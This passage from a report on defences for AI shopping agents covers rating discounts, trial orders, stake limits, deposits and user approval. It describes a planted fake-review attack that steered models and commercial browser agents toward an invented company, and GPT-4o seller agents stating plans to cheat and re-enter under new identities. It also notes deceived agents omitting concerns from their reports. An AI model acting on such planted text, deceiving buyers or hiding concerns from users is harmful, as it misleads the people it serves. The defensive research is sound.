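If new sellers started at 0.3, the deceiver would gain almost nothing by replacing an identity, but every honest newcomer would look like a cheat. Friedman and Resnick found that this distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when names are free.

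An agent can avoid part of the problem by checking how many votes a score is based on. The listings in this market showed the score without the vote count, so a buyer could not tell a new seller's 0.8 from one earned over ten sales. With the count, a buyer could have treated a 0.8 based on no votes as no evidence. In this market, such a score was a warning sign, because after the first rounds only the deceiver brought in new sellers. Real markets also have honest newcomers, and the simulation did not measure what they lose when buyers distrust them.

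### Discounting by the chance of manipulation

A discount on ratings can change which product an agent picks only if it differs between products. Gandhi and colleagues weight a product's rating much as Knapp's aware reader weights a single review, but they use the chance that the product has bought any reviews. They also replace the average quality with the quality expected of a product that has the same rating and has bought reviews.

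Suppose one kettle has 4.7 stars from 40 reviews and another has 4.5 stars from 1,500. The agent estimates a 40% chance that the first kettle has bought reviews and a 10% chance that the second does. If they do, it expects that honest ratings would be 3.9 for the first and 4.0 for the second. Its estimates are therefore 0.4 × 3.9 + 0.6 × 4.7 = 4.38 for the first kettle and 0.1 × 4.0 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.45 for the second, so it ranks the second kettle higher.

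Some evidence supports treating the two kettles differently. In Gandhi and colleagues' Amazon data, products that bought reviews had almost the same median rating as their close competitors (4.40 and 4.38), but far fewer reviews (a median of 77 compared with 274) and less time on sale (about 7 months compared with 13). An agent can often see both the number of reviews and the product's age.

This discount also penalises honest new products, since they have few reviews too. The agent needs current estimates for each category, and a seller who learns the rule can keep buying reviews until the count looks normal. Doing the calculation in code is probably safer than telling a model to be "a bit sceptical", since such instructions in ABxLab tended to turn a behaviour on or off rather than adjust it by degrees.

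### Waiting for a second source

An agent can also refuse to act on a claim until an independent source supports it. Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Servitude*, tested this against planted reviews. They asked models to recommend travel services, such as diving centres and taxi drivers, from a page on which a quarter of the reviews were fake. Each fake review described a danger at an established company, such as staff abandoning a family in a medical emergency, and then recommended an invented competitor called LocalGems.

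The models recommended LocalGems 0.7% of the time without fake reviews and 60.4% of the time with them. The rate was only 8.2% with reviews that accused the established companies of unethical conduct, and 6.8% with reviews that simply praised LocalGems. In one test on a page of 120 reviews, four fake ones succeeded 74% of the time, almost as often as 32 did (78%). The attack also worked on commercial browser agents that read a live web page. Microsoft Edge's Copilot chose LocalGems in all 20 trials, Perplexity's Comet in 12 and OpenAI's Codex browser in 4.

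Zendel and colleagues then added a prompt rule requiring the agent to treat a safety claim as unverified if only a small minority of sources made it, or if the accounts making it resembled one another in wording, timing or structure. The agent could mention such a claim but needed independent support before rejecting a company because of it. Across three models and 450 answers, the attack's success rate fell from 68.4% to 3.6%. The agents still mentioned the supposed danger in 98% of answers but rejected a company in only 4%, down from 91%.

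This effect is much larger than that of the sceptical prompt in the car market, but the attackers did not adapt to the rule. They could have spread the story over more accounts and websites and varied the wording, and an agent that sees only text would struggle to tell that the accounts were one source. The team also tested the rule only on safety claims. Fake reviews that compared companies on concrete qualities, such as the guide's knowledge, succeeded between 9% and 88% of the time depending on the model, and the rule does not cover them.

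The rule also delays genuine warnings. An agent that waited for a second report might have installed the GitHub malware that only one user had warned about.

Some tools check the seller's own text. *SCI-Defense* (2026) detects most listings that use persuasive arguments to influence a model, and wrongly flags about 1% of honest ones. It misses listings that merely sound certain or claim to suit every need. A bought five-star rating adds no text to the listing, so this kind of tool would not detect it.

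### A small order before a large one

Agents can also gather evidence by placing a small trial order. In the half-corrupted market described at the start, 57% of sellers with high scores are good. Suppose good sellers fulfil a small order properly 95% of the time and bad ones 30%. A successful trial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3.2. This raises the odds that a high-scoring seller is good from 57:43 to about 4.2:1, which is an 81% chance. A failed trial lowers the chance to 9%.

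Whether a trial is worth its price depends on the larger order. Suppose the agent wants a $500 data analysis. The analysis is worth $700 to its user if the seller is good and nothing if the seller is bad. With a 57% chance that the seller is good, ordering loses $101 on average. A successful trial raises that chance to 81%, and ordering then gains about $65 on average. The trial succeeds 67% of the time, so it is worth up to about $44. For a $40 kettle, a trial makes little sense, because the trial order would be the whole purchase.

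### Honest until the large order

The calculation assumes that bad sellers perform badly on small orders too, but a patient cheat fulfils small orders properly and waits for a large one. If half the bad sellers fulfil small orders as reliably as good sellers do, a successful trial raises the chance that the seller is good from 57% to only 67%, and the $500 order loses $32 on average. If all of them do, the chance stays at 57%.

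*ReputationPro* (2013) mentions a real case of this attack, in which a Californian cheated buyers out of more than $300,000 in total. In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (2009), Kerr and Cohen simulated the attack against several reputation systems. Cheats took payment and delivered nothing, and buyers found out 14 days later. The table shows the average cheat's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's.

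| How buyers judge sellers | Cheats at random | Honest on small sales, cheats on large ones | Always cheats, then returns under a new name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own experience only | 122% | 146% | 5,573% |
| All buyers' reports, by the beta rule | 63% | 126% | 229% |
| Own experience if sufficient, otherwise others' reports | 58% | 225% | 310% |
| Trust earned and spent in proportion to the value of each sale | 0% | 35% | 292% |

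Under the beta rule, cheating at random earned less than honesty, but building a reputation on small sales and then cheating on large ones earned more. This second strategy failed only against the system that took the value of sales into account. Each result comes from a single simulation run, although Kerr and Cohen report that results varied little between runs.

An agent can check how a seller performed on orders about the size of the one it is planning, since fifty successful $5 orders are weak evidence that a $2,000 one will go well. *ReputationPro* extends this to product categories, because a seller may be honest with cables and cheat with cameras. Narrowing the record this way leaves the agent with less evidence, as few sellers have many large sales on record. A data feed may also omit sale values.

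AI sellers can plan such attacks without being told to. Lei and colleagues asked GPT-4o sellers about their intentions during a ten-round simulation. All of them said they planned to cheat before the market closed, 63% said they planned to return under a new identity, and 23% said they planned to exploit a reputation built on small sales. These figures measure stated plans rather than actions, and a good reputation brought no extra sales in the simulation because buyers bought everything on offer whatever the seller's score.

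### Remembering past dealings

An agent's memory of its own purchases is the only record that outsiders cannot fill with fake reviews, but Kerr and Cohen's table shows that it works poorly alone. Buyers who relied only on their own experience had no warning about sellers they had never met, so cheats who kept changing names earned over 50 times as much as honest sellers. Buyers who stopped consulting others once they had enough experience were slow to notice when a seller turned bad. However, every buyer in the simulations reported honestly, which made shared reports look more reliable than they would be if some buyers lied.

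Memory also helps only if the agent draws the right conclusions from it. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had GPT-5.1 agents buy and sell expert services. An expert knew whether a customer's problem was big or small and could choose an inadequate treatment or overcharge for a cheap one. Over 16 rounds, customers in some markets could recognize the experts they had dealt with. This often reduced inadequate treatment and overcharging slightly, but it increased unnecessary treatment and had no consistent effect on welfare. Customers looked mainly at how low the prices were, rather than at which treatment those prices gave the expert a reason to choose.

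Agents from one company could pool their memories and learn faster. But the pool would itself be a reputation system, and attackers could try to get their own agents' reports into it.

### Limiting the stake

An agent that can't identify a patient cheat can still make cheating unprofitable by keeping each order small compared with the future business the seller is likely to get from the agent. Suppose a seller earns 25% on each honest sale, and after every order there is a 90% chance that the buyer will place another of the usual size. The seller's expected future profit is then 0.25 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.25 times the value of a usual order. A seller who takes the money and delivers nothing gains an extra 75% of the current order's price, so cheating pays only if the order is more than 2.25 / 0.75 = 3 times the usual size.

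This limit doesn't restrain a seller who is about to leave the market, or one who can win the same buyer back under a new name. A separate limit for each seller also fails if one person controls nine sellers, so the agent needs a limit on its total spending with unproven sellers. Splitting a job into stages keeps each payment small, but it adds fees and delays, and some purchases, such as a car, can't be split. Zhang and colleagues enforce this kind of limit outside the agent, with a program on the blockchain.

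The agent could also prefer sellers who back their claims with a deposit. In the simulation by Lei and colleagues, an item advertised as good sold for $8 and cost $4 to make if it was good or $2 if it was poor, so cheating raised the profit from $4 to $6. In some of the simulated markets, sellers could post an $8 deposit, which they lost if a buyer proved their claim false. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability *p*, a cheat who posts the deposit earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from selling honestly when *p* is above one in four.

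When sellers could post deposits, sales of falsely advertised items fell from about 46 to 14 per run. When messages told sellers they were in a price war, deposits made little difference to cheating. Buyers in the simulation could also prove that a claim was false for only $1, which is unrealistic for a service such as translation.

### Asking the user

An agent can ask the user for approval before a risky purchase. Suppose a fifth of an agent's purchases would be a total loss, the user would catch one in ten of those, and answering takes a minute that the user values at 50 cents. Asking then saves 2% of the price on average, so it is worthwhile for purchases above $25.

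The survey by Gandhi and colleagues showed that users can do little to help judge whether ratings are real. They know more about what they want and which terms they would accept. The most useful thing an agent can tell them may be a concern it has already found. In ScamWorld, most of the deceived agents that had noted a concern left it out of their messages.

Frequent requests for approval also defeat the purpose of having an agent, and people may start granting them without reading. Reid and colleagues warn that in systems with many agents, human oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene.

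### When distrust costs more than it saves

Each of these defences can make an agent too cautious. Suppose an agent assumes that its market is half corrupted, and so estimates that a high-scoring seller has a 57% chance of being good. If it requires at least a 70% chance to buy, it rejects all such sellers. If the market is actually honest, 80% of them are good, so the agent turns away four good sellers for every bad one it avoids.

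The right threshold for buying depends on the possible loss. If a good purchase gains the user *g* and a bad one loses *l*, buying is worthwhile when the chance that the seller is good exceeds *l* / (*g* + *l*). Take a $40 kettle that is worth $60 to the user if it is good and nothing if it is bad. Without a right of return, the threshold is 40 / 60, or 67%. If the user can return a bad kettle for $5 in postage, the threshold falls to 5 / 25, or 20%. At a 57% chance that the seller is good, the agent should therefore buy the kettle only if it can be returned, even though the ratings are equally doubtful in both cases. An agent can usually check the returns policy more easily than it can estimate how many reviews are fake.

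Distrust also hurts honest sellers. When Gandhi and colleagues simulated wary shoppers in a market with fixed prices and no fake reviews, products with no history of bought reviews sold 1.6% fewer units. Wary shoppers lose too, because they pass over good products. Price competition can make up for their losses, but only when many buyers are wary. A single unusually suspicious agent doesn't lower prices for its user.

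These defences hurt new sellers most, because nearly all of them count a short record against a seller. Small trial orders let new sellers start building a record while limiting how much the buyer can lose. But each agent has an incentive to let others place those orders and then read their ratings, and if all agents wait, an honest newcomer never gets a first order.
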